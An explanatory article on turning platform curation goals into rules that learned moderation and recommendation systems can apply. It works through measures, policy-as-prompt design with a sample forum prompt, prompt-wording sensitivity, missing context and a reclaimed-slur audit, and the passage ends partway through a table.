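# Specifying content curation goals for learned moderation and recommendation systems

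## What curation goals are and how platforms carry them out

Content curation on an online platform means deciding which posts, videos and comments may stay up, which should be shown to fewer people, and which should be recommended to whom. Large platforms receive far more material than their staff could review, so they leave most of these decisions to learned systems, which are software whose behaviour comes from examples or written instructions. Somebody has to tell such a system what to aim for. A curation goal is what the people responsible for a platform, its curators, want its moderation and ranking to achieve, whether or not anyone has written it down. Curators may be a policy team at a company, an editor at a news app or the volunteers who run a discussion group.

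A curation goal usually starts out vague. For example, a curator may want people to be able to argue on a forum without anyone degrading them. To turn that goal into decisions about which comments to remove, a platform writes a public rule and internal instructions, uses a model to score comments, and sets the score a comment must reach before the platform acts. At each step, the result can drift from what the curator meant.

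### Moderation and recommendation

Moderation determines whether an item may stay up and under what restrictions, while recommendation determines who sees which items and in what order. The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, defines both. It defines a recommender system as one that suggests or prioritises information for users, including through search results or by otherwise "determining the relative order or prominence of information displayed". It defines content moderation as activities aimed at illegal content or content that breaks the provider's own terms. Moderation measures include removing content, suspending accounts and demotion, which means showing an item to fewer people without removing it.

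Moderation and recommendation overlap, since a platform that demotes a post is using its recommender to moderate. The legal duties overlap as well. According to a 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, the Act has separate articles on recommender systems, including one that requires the largest platforms to offer a version without profiling, but its general articles on terms and on reasons for decisions also apply to demotion.

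Platforms need recommendation as well as moderation because a forum that removed every violation would still have to put the remaining posts in some order, and no order is neutral. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure* (2026) describes a simulation in which users reacted to posts at random, so no post merited more attention than another. When the simulated feed ranked posts by popularity, the correlation between a post's early reactions and its later visibility had reached 0.98 by the tenth hour of the post's 72-hour life. With collaborative filtering, which recommends what similar users reacted to, the correlation disappeared. Real users don't react at random, but the simulation isolates the effect of the ranking rule.

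Good ranking can't replace moderation either. Illegal material does not become acceptable at the bottom of a feed, and attention brings trouble of its own. *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* (2025), an audit of Reddit's r/popular feed, found that posts in higher positions had a larger share of undesirable activity. (How much of that the position caused, and how much came with the kind of post that becomes popular, is harder to say.)

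Platforms increasingly reduce the visibility of "borderline" posts, which are offensive but break no rule, usually without telling the author or viewers, according to *Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026), which covers two trials on the neighbourhood network Nextdoor. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to give a statement of reasons when they demote a post for being illegal or breaching their terms. This duty does not seem to cover posts that are legal and within the terms, so the goal behind demoting them can stay unwritten.

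### An example rule

Take a discussion forum whose curators have written this:

> Do not post degrading attacks on people for who they are. You may criticise ideas, beliefs and institutions. You may quote an attack to condemn it. Members of a group may use terms that the group has reclaimed.

A reclaimed term is a slur that members of the targeted group now use about themselves, often with pride. The rule is short and most people would understand it immediately, but three of its four sentences give permissions that depend on who is speaking and why.

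Large platforms have similar rules. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy, which applies to Facebook, Instagram and Threads, forbids direct attacks on people "rather than concepts or institutions" on the basis of characteristics such as race, religious affiliation, disability or caste. It lets users repeat slurs or other people's hateful speech to condemn or report it, and use slurs "self-referentially or in an empowering way", as long as their intention is clear. If it is unclear, Meta may remove the post. The advertising version of the policy is stricter and bars slurs in any context, including uses that Meta permits in ordinary posts. A platform can therefore allow a word in one place and ban it in another, depending on what its curators want from each.

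### The path of an item

Suppose a member of the forum quotes an insult against a religious minority and adds that nobody should have to put up with it. The forum would handle the comment roughly as follows.

1. The member uploads the comment, and software compares it with lists of forbidden words and known forbidden files.
2. A classifier scores it. A classifier is a model that outputs a label or a probability that an item breaks a rule or has a given quality: here, perhaps, a probability of 0.83 that the comment is a degrading attack.
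3. Depending on the score, the platform leaves the comment alone, hides it or sends it to a human reviewer. Reports from users feed into the same step. *SoK* (2022), a survey of moderation research, mentions both platforms that delete a post once enough users have flagged it and platforms that pass flagged posts to moderators.
4. When another member opens the forum, the recommender collects candidates, meaning posts that it might show. On its For You feed, X (2026) draws them partly from accounts the user follows and partly from the rest of the platform, by machine-learned retrieval.
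5. A model scores each candidate for this particular reader. X's model predicts more than 15 kinds of action and combines the predictions with weights, according to Wallaroo Media's *The X Algorithm Explained* (2026), a marketing agency's summary of the code that X released. The formula that does the combining is the value function.
6. The system sorts the candidates and shows the top ones. In Wallaroo Media's account, X runs one more visibility check after the sorting.
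7. If the platform has hidden the comment, its author can appeal. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms have to publish how many complaints they receive, the median time they take to decide them and how often they reverse themselves.

These steps do not always happen in the order listed. Reports often arrive after the recommender has shown an item to thousands of people, and removing it then does not help those who have already read it.

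### From word lists to models that read the rule

The automated checks in steps 1 and 2 come from different periods. Palla, Redondo García and colleagues (2025), who work at Spotify, trace the history in *Policy-as-Prompt*. Early tools matched keywords or hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from files to recognise exact copies. A small alteration was enough to get past them. Keyword filters also made what *TAR on Social Media* (2021) calls "embarrassing mistakes". On the example forum, a word list would delete the attack, the condemnation that quotes it and the reclaimed use, but would miss any attack that avoided the listed words.

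Trained classifiers came next. People label many posts as violating or not, and a training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The first language representations used for this work, such as Word2Vec and GloVe, placed words with similar meanings near each other, so a classifier could catch variations on a known insult. BERT and its relatives represented each word in the context of its sentence, which improved detection of sarcasm and coded language. The survey *SoK* reports that Facebook adopted models of this family against hate speech, and that performance can fall sharply on examples unlike the training data.

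A classifier of this kind learns the definitions its labellers used. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) note that a change in policy or community norms can require new labelled data or an adaptation of the model, and that the same expression may deserve different decisions in different communities. Platforms can avoid this problem by giving a large language model the text of the rule for each decision, a method called policy-as-prompt. Curators can then change the rule by editing the text. Palla and colleagues describe these systems as working alongside human moderators who oversee them, though companies are giving more of the work to AI. Meta (2026), for example, plans to deploy more advanced AI across its enforcement over the next few years and keep people for the highest-risk decisions.

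### From principle to action

Whatever the model, the curator's intention reaches it through a series of translations. The table follows the forum's rule through them.

| Link | On the forum | What can be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Principle | People can argue here without anyone degrading them. | Curators may disagree about what they want and never notice, because the wording is loose enough for all of them. |
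| Policy | The four sentences of the rule. | A short public text leaves out cases that its authors would have decided without hesitation. |
| Enforcement guideline | Internal instructions, for instance that comparing a group to vermin counts as degrading. | Criteria that every reviewer can apply in the same way may cut out the judgement that the policy relied on. |
| Labels or prompt | Reviewers label 20,000 comments, or an engineer puts the rule into a prompt. | Reviewers disagree and old labels outlive a revised guideline, while in a prompt a change of layout alone can alter decisions. |
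| Model score | The quoted insult gets 0.83. | The score may follow the offensive words and miss the sentence that condemns them. |
| Threshold or weight | The forum hides anything above 0.8, or subtracts points from it in the ranking. | A single number may strike a balance between wrongful removals and missed attacks that no curator chose. |
| Action | The comment disappears. | A platform with few available actions may remove what its curators only wanted fewer people to see. |

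The two routes in the fourth row fail in different ways. Palla and colleagues observe that individual misunderstandings partly average out across thousands of labels, whereas a prompt has no such redundancy and must itself convey every nuance of the policy. They also note that after a bad decision it can be very hard to tell whether the fault lay in the policy text, the model's interpretation of it, or the combination.

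A platform can fail to apply an exception that its written policy contains. Meta's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) describes five posts that the company removed under its hateful conduct policy. In one, a Greek podcast clip, a drag queen used a slur for gay men about themselves. Another, from India, told the story of Udaiya Chamar, a nineteenth-century revolutionary whose name contains a caste term that has been used as a slur. After the Oversight Board, the outside body that reviews some of Meta's decisions, raised the cases, Meta concluded that all five removals were errors and restored the posts. The written policy already allowed them, so the errors occurred in applying the policy. Meta does not say at what stage they occurred, or whether a person or a model made the initial decisions. Curators need measurements to learn how common such errors are, because five cases that reached a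 review board cannot show this.

### The basic measures

Suppose members write 10,000 comments a day on the forum and 100 of them break the rule. The prevalence of violations, their share of all items, is 1 per cent. A classifier flags 150 comments, of which 90 really are violations. Then:

- precision, the share of flagged items that truly violate, is 90/150, or 60 per cent;
- recall, the share of true violations that the classifier flags, is 90/100, or 90 per cent.

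If the forum hides everything flagged, hiding the 60 harmless comments is over-enforcement, and leaving up the 10 attacks the program missed is under-enforcement. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a program that never flagged anything would be right 99 per cent of the time.

Precision depends on prevalence as well as on the model. On a day with only 10 violations among the 10,000 comments, the same classifier with the same error rates would catch 9 of them and still flag about 60 harmless comments, so its precision would drop to about 13 per cent. Recall takes more work to measure than precision, because somebody has to read a sample of the thousands of unflagged comments to estimate how many attacks were missed. *TAR on Social Media* compares moderation to the search for documents in a lawsuit, where it is also important not to miss relevant material. The Digital Services Act requires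 providers to publish figures of this kind, namely indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated moderation.

Prevalence can also be measured by views. If the 100 violating comments receive 2,000 of the day's million views, prevalence is 1 per cent by items but 0.2 per cent by views. Demoting those comments can lower prevalence by views without changing prevalence by items.

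The basic measure in ranking is engagement, which Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) define in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* as an action a user takes on an item, such as a click, a like, a reply or time spent watching. If 1,000 people see a comment and 40 reply, the reply rate is 4 per cent, whether the replies are thanks or abuse.

### Three different targets

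That indifference matters because most large platforms rank their feeds mainly by predicted engagement. Cunningham and colleagues, drawing on a workshop with practitioners from seven platforms, found strong evidence that this kind of ranking brings users back more than a chronological feed does, which gives platforms a commercial reason to use it.

The platform's business aim is for people to come back, which is easily confused with what the curators want and what users would say they want. Suppose the forum has a long, bitter thread about a religious doctrine, full of remarks that stop just short of degrading anyone. The curators want the argument to continue with less contempt. A reader may open the thread every hour and still say, if asked, that they want less like it. By the company's measure, the thread is very successful. Mark Zuckerberg said in 2018, in a passage that Cunningham and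 colleagues quote, that as content approaches the line of what Facebook allows, people engage with it more, "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". This is a chief executive's summary rather than data, but many workshop participants also reported that quality scores and predicted engagement were negatively correlated on their platforms, though not everywhere.

A platform's business aim and its curators' intentions are not always opposed. Facebook removed some of the quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active. A company that looked only at the first month would have concluded that the quality terms reduced users' activity, so the gap between the two aims depends partly on how long the company is willing to wait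 for results.

It also depends on who holds which controls. Volunteer moderators on Reddit write and enforce their communities' rules, but they have little influence over the algorithm that can send a crowd of strangers into a thread. The audit *Examining Algorithmic Curation on Social Media* points out this limit and recommends giving moderators ways to override the algorithm.

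## Writing a policy that a model can apply

The forum's rule has 38 words. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) reports the word counts of four platforms' moderation policies as 3,014 for Bluesky, 9,412 for X, 10,643 for TikTok and 26,298 for Meta. Of Meta's 26,298 words, 21,288 are detail on how to enforce the rules.

Policies grow because a short rule leaves a lot to its reader. A human reviewer who is unsure what counts as degrading can ask a colleague. A language model that receives the 38 words as a prompt has nobody to ask, and its training fills the gaps. Even the most capable models tend to classify content in line with their own safety training, according to Willner (2026), in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*. (Dave Willner used to head trust and safety at OpenAI and has since co-founded Zentropi,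 which develops a classifier meant to follow the supplied text instead, so he has an interest in the point.)

Curators put up with this because a prompt is easy to revise. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents that ease as the main advantage of its model, which takes a policy and an item and returns a decision with its reasoning.

The prompt usually joins three texts: an instruction, the policy and the item. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the model's task as estimating

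P(y = 1 | instruction, policy, content),

where y = 1 means that the content violates the policy. Because the policy is part of the condition, a change in its wording can shift the probability for every comment on the forum, including comments that the curators weren't thinking about when they made the change. Nor is the curators' text always the only instruction. As Neumann, Turk and colleagues (2026), in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT*, point out, the company that built the model may have its own prompt above the forum's, and the model is supposed to give that one priority.

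### From four sentences to six questions

The rule contains several terms that need definitions, including "degrading", "for who they are", "condemn" and "reclaimed". Willner and Chakrabarti (2024) warn in *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification* that without a list of protected groups, a model may overlook gender or extend protection to hobbyists. Their own list includes race, caste, serious disease and sexual orientation, and explicitly excludes political ideology and profession. It omits age, which Bluesky's guidelines include. The forum's curators may never have discussed age, but they will have to decide whether to protect it when they write their list.

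Next, the curators split the rule into yes-or-no questions that a model can answer. *Content Moderation for Evolving Policies using Binary Question Answering* (Mullick, Bhambhani and colleagues, 2023) describes doing this at LinkedIn. They break a policy into "themes", the smallest parts that make sense by themselves, turn each theme into a question, and join the answers with AND and OR. Their sample hate speech policy marks a post as a violation if the post mentions hateful speech AND mentions at least one inherent trait, such as race, disability or caste.

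On the forum, that logic would catch a member who quotes an insult to condemn it, since the comment mentions both hateful speech and a religion. The permissions therefore need questions too, and the curators have to say how these relate to the prohibition. *RuleSafe-VL* (2026) represents a policy as a graph of individual rules linked by the relations between them. One relation is the override, where one rule cancels the usual effect of another. The forum's sentences on quoting and on reclaimed terms are overrides. The sentence on criticising ideas belongs in a definition instead, because it limits what counts as an attack.

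The order of the questions matters because a comment that meets one condition may never reach the next. Willner and Chakrabarti compare the categories in a policy to a series of sieves and advise putting the most common category first, which on most platforms is allowed content. Mullick and colleagues use a similar order to save computing. They first ask whether a post involves the policy's general theme, and ask the detailed questions only if it does.

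Curators must also decide which content to block even when an exception applies. For example, a comment might condemn an attack on a neighbour but also give the neighbour's address. The four sentences would allow it. A question about addresses has to come before the exceptions, or the model will allow the comment as a condemnation before checking it for an address.

The *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard*, which OpenAI wrote with ROOST, a developer of open-source safety tools, tells policy authors to avoid words like "generally" and "usually" and to provide a route to manual review for ambiguous cases. It also tells them to include four to six short borderline examples, with some on each side of the line, and to state the exact output format near the top and again before the examples. OpenAI claims that the model reasons more carefully when it must give the number of the decisive rule and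 a brief reason, but answering with only 0 or 1 is faster.

For the forum, the result might look like this. JSON is a standard text format that other software can read.

> INSTRUCTIONS
>
> Classify one forum comment under the rule on degrading attacks. Answer the questions in order and stop at the first that gives a decision. Return only a JSON object with three fields: decision (ALLOW, VIOLATES or REVIEW), question (the number of the question that gave the decision) and reason (one sentence).
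>
> DEFINITIONS
>
> - Protected characteristic: race, ethnicity, nationality, caste, religion, disability, serious disease, age, sex, gender identity or sexual orientation.
> - Target: a person or group whom the comment identifies by a protected characteristic. Ideas, beliefs, books, governments and religious institutions are not targets.
> - Degrade: call a target less than human or inferior by nature; compare a target to vermin, filth or disease; wish harm on a target; or use a slur for a target.
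> - Condemn: reject an attack in the writer's own words, in the same comment.
> - Reclaimed term: a slur on the forum's list, which follows the examples.
>
> QUESTIONS
>
> 1. Does any part of the comment, including quotations, mention a target? No: ALLOW.
> 2. Does any part degrade a target? No: ALLOW. Unclear: REVIEW.
> 3. Does the writer call for harm to a target in their own words, or does any part reveal where a target lives or works? Yes: VIOLATES.
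> 4. Is every degrading passage a quotation or report of someone else's words that the writer condemns? Yes: ALLOW. Unclear: REVIEW.
> 5. Is the only degrading element a reclaimed term that the writer uses for themselves or for a group they say they belong to? Yes: ALLOW. Membership unclear: REVIEW.
> 6. All other comments: VIOLATES.
>
> Return only the JSON object.
>
> EXAMPLES
>
> - "Quaker theology is nonsense." ALLOW, 1.
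> - "Quakers are rats." VIOLATES, 6.
> - "He called us rats for being Quakers. Shameful." ALLOW, 4.
> - "As someone here once put it, 'Quakers are rats.'" VIOLATES, 6.
> - "I'm a gay man and a proud [reclaimed term]." ALLOW, 5.
> - "[Reclaimed term]s make the best quiz teams." REVIEW, 5.

The prompt is about ten times as long as the rule, and much of the added text is new policy. Nobody had said before that a condemnation must appear in the same comment as the quotation, or that a writer who uses a reclaimed term must mention belonging to the group.

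The curators could have made other choices. Willner and Chakrabarti exclude reclaimed slurs from their definition of a slur, reasoning that the words now usually have a positive or neutral meaning. That exclusion would make question 5 unnecessary, but it would also let outsiders use the terms, which the forum's rule permits only for members. Willner and Chakrabarti put quotations in a separate category called "contextualized hate", the least severe of three. With such a label, the forum could count condemnations and later treat them differently without rewriting the definition of an attack.

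### Three comments

The first example is a plain attack, "Quakers are vermin and always have been." It mentions a target (question 1) and compares that target to vermin (2). It contains no call for harm and no address (3). The words are the writer's own (4), and "vermin" is not a reclaimed term (5). The comment therefore reaches question 6 and violates the rule.

The example with the quotation is "Someone wrote under my post that 'Quakers are vermin'. Nobody should have to put up with that." The first three answers are the same as before, because quotations count under the prompt. The answer to question 4 changes the result to ALLOW, because the member rejects the attack in the second sentence. A model that gets question 4 wrong will treat the member who objected to the insult like the member who wrote it.

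The joke is harder to classify: "Put out one casserole and the Quakers come running. Like mice, honestly." A model could answer question 2 in three ways. If it reads "mice" as vermin, the joke continues to question 6 and breaks the rule. If it reads "like mice" as meaning only that Quakers turn up quickly when there is food, the comment degrades nobody. A careful model might answer that it is unclear and send the comment to a person. The thread might show that the writer is a Quaker teasing friends, but the model doesn't have the thread. Even the thread would not be enough to decide, because the rule lets members of a group use reclaimed terms but doesn't mention jokes about their own group.

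Human reviewers would have decided such jokes one at a time, probably in different ways, and the curators might not have noticed. When the policy is written as a prompt, the curators can see that it doesn't cover these jokes. They can write that comparing someone to an animal is degrading even in jest. That rule is easy to apply but will remove some affectionate teasing. Or they can have the model judge whether the joke expresses contempt, which is closer to what they care about but brings back the uncertainty.

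### One long policy or several short ones

OpenAI says gpt-oss-safeguard produces reasonable output with policies of around 10,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), but in early testing 400 to 600 tokens seemed to work best. The forum's prompt is roughly in that range. OpenAI also found small but meaningful losses of accuracy as it added more policies to the same prompt, and suggests compressing each policy to 300 to 600 tokens. Meta's policy would be about 35,000 tokens by the usual conversion, so anyone following this advice would have to break it up.

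Long policies look better in tests on other models. Majumdar and colleagues labelled 4,000 Bluesky posts by hand and gave current models either Bluesky's label definitions alone or the definitions with reasons, enforcement details or both. On 1,000 random posts, the additions roughly halved the share that the models flagged and raised the F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, by up to 25 per cent. With the full policy of about 3,000 words, Google's Gemini 3.5 reached 0.60. However, only about 27 of the random posts (2.7 per cent) were violations, so a few different decisions would change these scores.

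Models may not use everything in a long policy. When Majumdar and colleagues asked Gemma 4, an open-weight model from Google, for supporting excerpts, it left half of the policy's 177 rules uncited. But many of the rules had nothing to apply to, because the policy covers things like copyright and spam, and the researchers had left out posts that Bluesky had labelled as spam. A model's citations also may not reflect what determined its answer.

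Two experiments by Palla and colleagues help to reconcile the advice. In one, they lengthened a policy without adding to its meaning, and accuracy fell. In the other, they started from one-line descriptions and added facts and examples step by step, and average accuracy rose, though some categories gained more than others. Length therefore seems to matter less than whether each sentence draws a distinction. This is a reason for the forum to keep its definition of "condemn" and cut any paragraph on the value of respectful debate.

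With separate prompts for attacks, spam and posting private addresses, the forum could test each rule alone, but it would have to call the model three times for each comment. The curators would also have to state which rule takes precedence when a comment breaks two.

### Definitions or procedures

OpenAI's template consists mainly of definitions, with lists of content that does and doesn't violate the policy. Willner and Chakrabarti add numbered steps. Mullick and colleagues use the model only to answer questions, and ordinary software applies the logic that combines the answers. When the policy changes, the curators add or remove a question and adjust the logic.

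They compared this design with conventional classifiers by measuring recall at 95 per cent precision. The design raised recall from 79 to 86 per cent on hate speech, and from 11 to 34 per cent on a spam policy to which the researchers had added themes missing from the training data. The gain in adaptability is large, but 34 per cent recall still misses most of the new spam. Both systems used older language models that needed training on labelled posts, so the results are weak evidence of how well a current model would apply a list of definitions.

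The Bluesky tests provide some indirect evidence for procedures. Gemma 4 often labelled a post as rude where Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model from Alibaba, labelled it safe. In those cases Gemma 4 tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen 3.5 the exceptions, though both had the same policy text. A stated order of questions might have removed some of these disagreements by fixing when an exception applies. It would not have removed all of them, since two of the researchers reviewed the rude-or-safe cases and agreed on the better decision in only 40 per cent.

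Errors add up over the steps of a procedure. If a model answered each of five questions correctly 95 per cent of the time, and its mistakes were independent, it would get all five right for only 77 per cent of comments. This is a reason not to split a rule more finely than necessary, though many of those mistakes wouldn't change the outcome and the early exits help. But a procedure also lets curators see where a decision went wrong. If the forum removes the condemning comment and the output lists question 6, the model must have answered question 4 incorrectly.

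### With or without examples

Both guides recommend including examples. Willner and Chakrabarti recommend listing what a category excludes before what it includes, since most content falls outside any given category. Neither guide reports a measurement of whether this helps.

Examples work less well as a substitute for rules. *Open-Domain Safety Policy Construction* (2026) describes a system that searches the web and drafts a structured policy from what it finds. On a moderation benchmark covering five domains, two compact models did better with these policies than with only a definition or a few examples. Majumdar and colleagues replaced Bluesky's detailed rules with ten typical past decisions for each label. Gemini 3.5 scored about the same (0.59 against 0.60) but cost 2.7 times as much, and Gemma 4 ran 6.5 times more slowly, because the examples included images.

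The choice of examples made a big difference. When the researchers picked the past decisions most similar to the post under review, the models flagged too many posts, especially as rude. All of these examples of violations came from Bluesky's moderation, and the researchers judged that about 16 per cent of a sample of its labelled posts were harmless, so some of the examples probably misled the models. These results don't test OpenAI's advice to add a few borderline cases to a written rule. Precedents, past cases that a system looks up to decide a new one, are a different use of examples and raise questions of context.

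### The same policy in different words

A model may apply the same rules differently depending on how the prompt is written. Palla and colleagues tested this with moderators from a large music platform, using 2,115 labelled requests that users had typed to create playlists. GPT-4o-mini had to sort each request into a category such as hate, self-harm or no violation. The researchers rewrote the policy in five ways: with altered punctuation, with bullet points and sections, in a shorter form, in a longer form, and in plain language for human annotators.

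The structured version had the highest average accuracy over five runs, and the verbose version had the lowest. Switching between plain text and data formats such as XML and JSON also changed the results. The punctuated and concise versions had nearly equal accuracy, at 0.7890 and 0.7897, but gave different answers to some of the same requests. Researchers use the term predictive multiplicity for cases where models or prompts with equal accuracy make different individual decisions. Two prompts that each get 21 of 100 requests wrong may fail on the same 21, or they may disagree on as many as 42.

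A member of the forum could therefore lose a comment because of where somebody put a comma in the prompt, and the curators couldn't tell from the accuracy figure. Palla and colleagues recommend testing a range of plausible wordings before choosing one. For example, the forum could run two versions of the prompt on the same day's comments and have a person read the comments for which they lead to different decisions.

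GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024, and the problem may have shrunk since. Palla and colleagues found that style still affected larger models, but less. In one comparison, the structured and plain-language versions had nearly the same average accuracy, but the plain-language version was about five points more accurate on hate.

More recent tests give mixed results. *Safety-Flag* (2026) reports that Gemma-2-9B, a small model also from 2024, wrongly flagged 26 per cent of harmless items on an ethics benchmark and missed 6 per cent of harmful ones. After the researchers swapped the letters that stood for "flag" and "do not flag", it wrongly flagged 4 per cent and missed 46 per cent. Current models look steadier. In the Bluesky tests, 95 to 96 per cent of a model's decisions stayed the same whether it received a short or a detailed policy.

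At the remaining rate of 4 or 5 per cent, rewriting the forum's rule would change the decisions on 400 to 500 of a day's 10,000 comments, when only 100 break the rule. The real figure would probably be lower, because the Bluesky collection has far more borderline material than a normal day's posts. Majumdar and colleagues varied how much policy the models received but not its layout, so their result doesn't show whether bullet points and commas still affect 2026 models.

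### Rules that suit the machine

If structured text scores best, platforms have a reason to write structured rules. Palla and colleagues warn that experts may then come to favour wording that a model handles well, even where it doesn't quite match the policy's aim, and may drop rules that depend on context. Palla and colleagues compare the possible result to the Television Code of the 1950s and 1960s, standard broadcast guidelines under which local American stations came to show much the same material whatever their communities needed.

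Neumann and colleagues extend the argument to volunteer-run communities. Moderators who apply a rule themselves learn how members use words and revise the rule accordingly. If a model applies the rule instead, they lose some of that knowledge and may start rewording their guidelines to prevent the model's mistakes. Norms would then change partly in response to new model releases. Neither paper documents a platform where this has happened.

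People who write policies for models reply that the old flexibility often hid disagreement. *Policy-to-Prompt*, a guide from the moderation vendor Logora, describes breaking policies into yes-or-no questions and repeatedly finding rules that no two experienced reviewers had ever applied the same way. Such a rule was never really in force, because each decision depended on what the reviewer on duty thought the rule meant.

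A policy on teenagers and self-harm shows what such precision involves. Vys' *[What It Takes] To Write LLM-Friendly Content Moderation Policy* describes how Vys, which works on child safety, wrote it with Zentropi. They had to assign each kind of content one of four outcomes, from removal to normal display, for each of two age ranges. In the policy for 13- to 15-year-olds, they chose to remove posts in which teenagers try to counsel someone who is suicidal. They say that where the evidence was incomplete, they accepted more over-removal to protect younger users. Critics can contest that choice because it is in writing. Vys also acknowledges that machine execution gains consistency but loses much of the flexibility that sensitive subjects need.

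All the evidence for this reply comes from organisations that sell or promote such systems, but the forum's rule supports part of it. The curators learned from writing the prompt that they had no position on age or on affectionate jokes, and it's better for them to know. The reply is weaker where curators agree on cases but can't explain why. Willner concedes that a machine may not be able to interpret "this feels creepy", and that the method may not suit highly subjective categories. A platform that uses only models for enforcement would be tempted to drop such a rule, even if its reviewers had applied it quite consistently.

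The forum's curators could find out which of the two is happening. Before rewriting the rule, each curator judges the same fifty borderline comments using the original four sentences. After the rewrite, they compare their decisions with the prompt's. If the curators disagreed with each other about a comment, the new text has settled something the original rule left open. If they all agreed and the prompt gives a different answer, either the model has misapplied the text or the curators have changed their policy to suit the model. Reading the decisive question against the comment will usually show which.

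## Supplying the context that the written rule leaves out

Suppose a forum member writes "Rats, the lot of them." The comment refers to actual rats if it answers a question about what has been eating the birdseed behind a Quaker meeting house, but if it answers a post about the Quakers who meet there, it compares people to vermin and breaks the rule. The words are the same in both cases, so the curators can't solve this by rewording the prompt, and the model needs information from outside the comment, such as the post it answers.

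### What a platform knows and what it has to guess

A platform already has some of the missing information and could guess some of the rest, though this usually weakens privacy or equal treatment.

| Missing information | Example on the forum | Can the platform know it? | Cost of using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who speaks, and to whom | A member uses a slur that their own group has reclaimed. | It holds account histories and whatever members state about themselves. It could guess religion or sexuality from past comments, but not reliably. | A guess creates a record of something the member may have told nobody. Relying on statements alone denies the exception to members who keep quiet. |
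| The surrounding thread | "Rats, the lot of them" follows a question about birdseed. | It holds the public thread, but not what the members said to each other elsewhere. | Small for public comments. Reading private messages would be a serious intrusion. |
| Community norms | Regulars in the chess section insult each other's play and nobody minds. | It holds each section's rules and past decisions, and could infer unwritten norms from what moderators leave up. | The same comment stays up in one section and not in another. Inferred norms follow the majority's habits, which a minority may only have put up with. |
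| Place and language | A surname in one country is an insult in another. | It usually has a language setting and an approximate location, and could infer a dialect from the text. | Tracking location costs privacy. Speakers of dialects that the model knows poorly suffer more mistakes. |
| Current events | A harmless phrase becomes a taunt after an attack on a meeting house. | It could look up the news or notice a sudden rise in the phrase. The model's training may have ended before the event. | Little privacy, but a platform is likely to notice events in large countries sooner than in small ones. |
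| The speaker's purpose | A member repeats an insult and adds nothing. | It can't know this. It can only infer it from the words, the thread and the member's past behaviour. | Judging by past behaviour gives two members different decisions on the same comment. |

Some communities treat speakers differently on purpose. *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (2025), a study of rules across thousands of Reddit communities, has a category for "user-related" rules, including some that treat two users differently for posting the same content. The category covers requirements for verification or prior approval, which moderators can check against a list. The forum has no list of its gay or Quaker members, and many of them wouldn't want one. European data protection law also restricts the processing of data on religion and sexual orientation more tightly than that of most other personal data. Question 5 of the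 forum's prompt therefore relies on what writers say about themselves in the comment. This protects privacy, but anyone can lie, and a member who isn't out can't use the exception.

The thread is much easier to supply, but it may help less than expected. Mazzoni and Failla quote results from PluRule, a benchmark in which a model must name the rule a Reddit comment broke or answer that it broke none. GPT-5.2 was right on 55.0 per cent of comments without further context and 57.7 per cent with the most helpful combination of context. Half the comments break no rule, so a program that always answered "none" would score 50 per cent.

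### A missing fact or a gap in the rule

The model can apply the rule to the birdseed comment once it sees the question above it. In other cases, the model has every relevant fact and the rule still doesn't settle the answer. Suppose two members have both said in the thread that they are gay, and one uses a reclaimed slur to humiliate the other. The curators never decided whether the permission for reclaimed terms covers such an insult. The longer prompt doesn't settle it either, because question 5 covers writers who use the term for themselves or their group, and it is unclear whether insulting one other member of the group counts.

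The two failures need different remedies. The forum can supply a missing fact by fetching the thread or sending the comment to a person who can investigate, but the curators have to decide how to fill a gap in the rule. Giving the model more threads and profiles won't close that gap and may hide it, since a model will usually return an answer anyway. To find out which failure they have, the curators can review a disputed comment together with everything the platform could know about it. The model probably lacked a fact if they then agree, while continued disagreement means the rule has a gap.

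A model can also get a decision wrong when it has both the fact and a clear rule. *GMP* (2026), a benchmark that tests models under four sets of rules for different settings, includes an esports chat where insults are allowed. GPT-4.1 (2025) had a precision of 0.72 on shopping reviews but 0.51 on the esports chat. Its instructions said insults were allowed, but it seems to have reacted to the offensive words instead.

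*RuleSafe-VL* tested models on 2,166 image-and-text cases. The models were especially weak at identifying when a fact was missing and at revising the outcome once they received it. If the forum starts supplying threads as context, its curators should therefore check on a sample whether the decisions that should change do.

### The audit of reclaimed slurs

Reclaimed slurs are a hard test because the speaker's identity and purpose both matter, but the text often includes neither. In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested nine systems on 300 English posts, 100 each for the n-word, the b-word and the f-word (here, the slur for gay men).

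Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, had collected the posts and recruited 21 annotators from the Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities. At least five people from the relevant community labelled each post. They had to assume that the post's author belonged to the group and say whether the slur expressed pride, camaraderie or neither. Chance and Chang counted pride and camaraderie as reclaimed use and "neither" as derogatory use. By majority vote, about 59 per cent of the posts were reclaimed uses.

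They measured agreement between the systems and the annotators with Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. Across all three slurs, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. Agreement was highest on the b-word. On the f-word, some model families scored above zero and others below. On the n-word, only Llama 3 scored above zero, at 0.04.

| System | Match with the annotators' labels | Effect of added definitions |
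|---|---|---|
| *General models* | | |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | Highest F1 of the general models | Closer to the labels |
| Llama 3 (Meta) | The only kappa above zero on the n-word | Further from the labels |
| Gemma 2 (Google) | Among the weakest without definitions | Closer to the labels |
| WildChat | Below chance on the n-word | Further from the labels |
| *Moderation models* | | |
| Omni-Moderation (OpenAI) | F1 slightly below GPT-4o | Closer to the labels |
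| LlamaGuard 3 (Meta) | F1 0.01 above Llama 3 | Does not apply |
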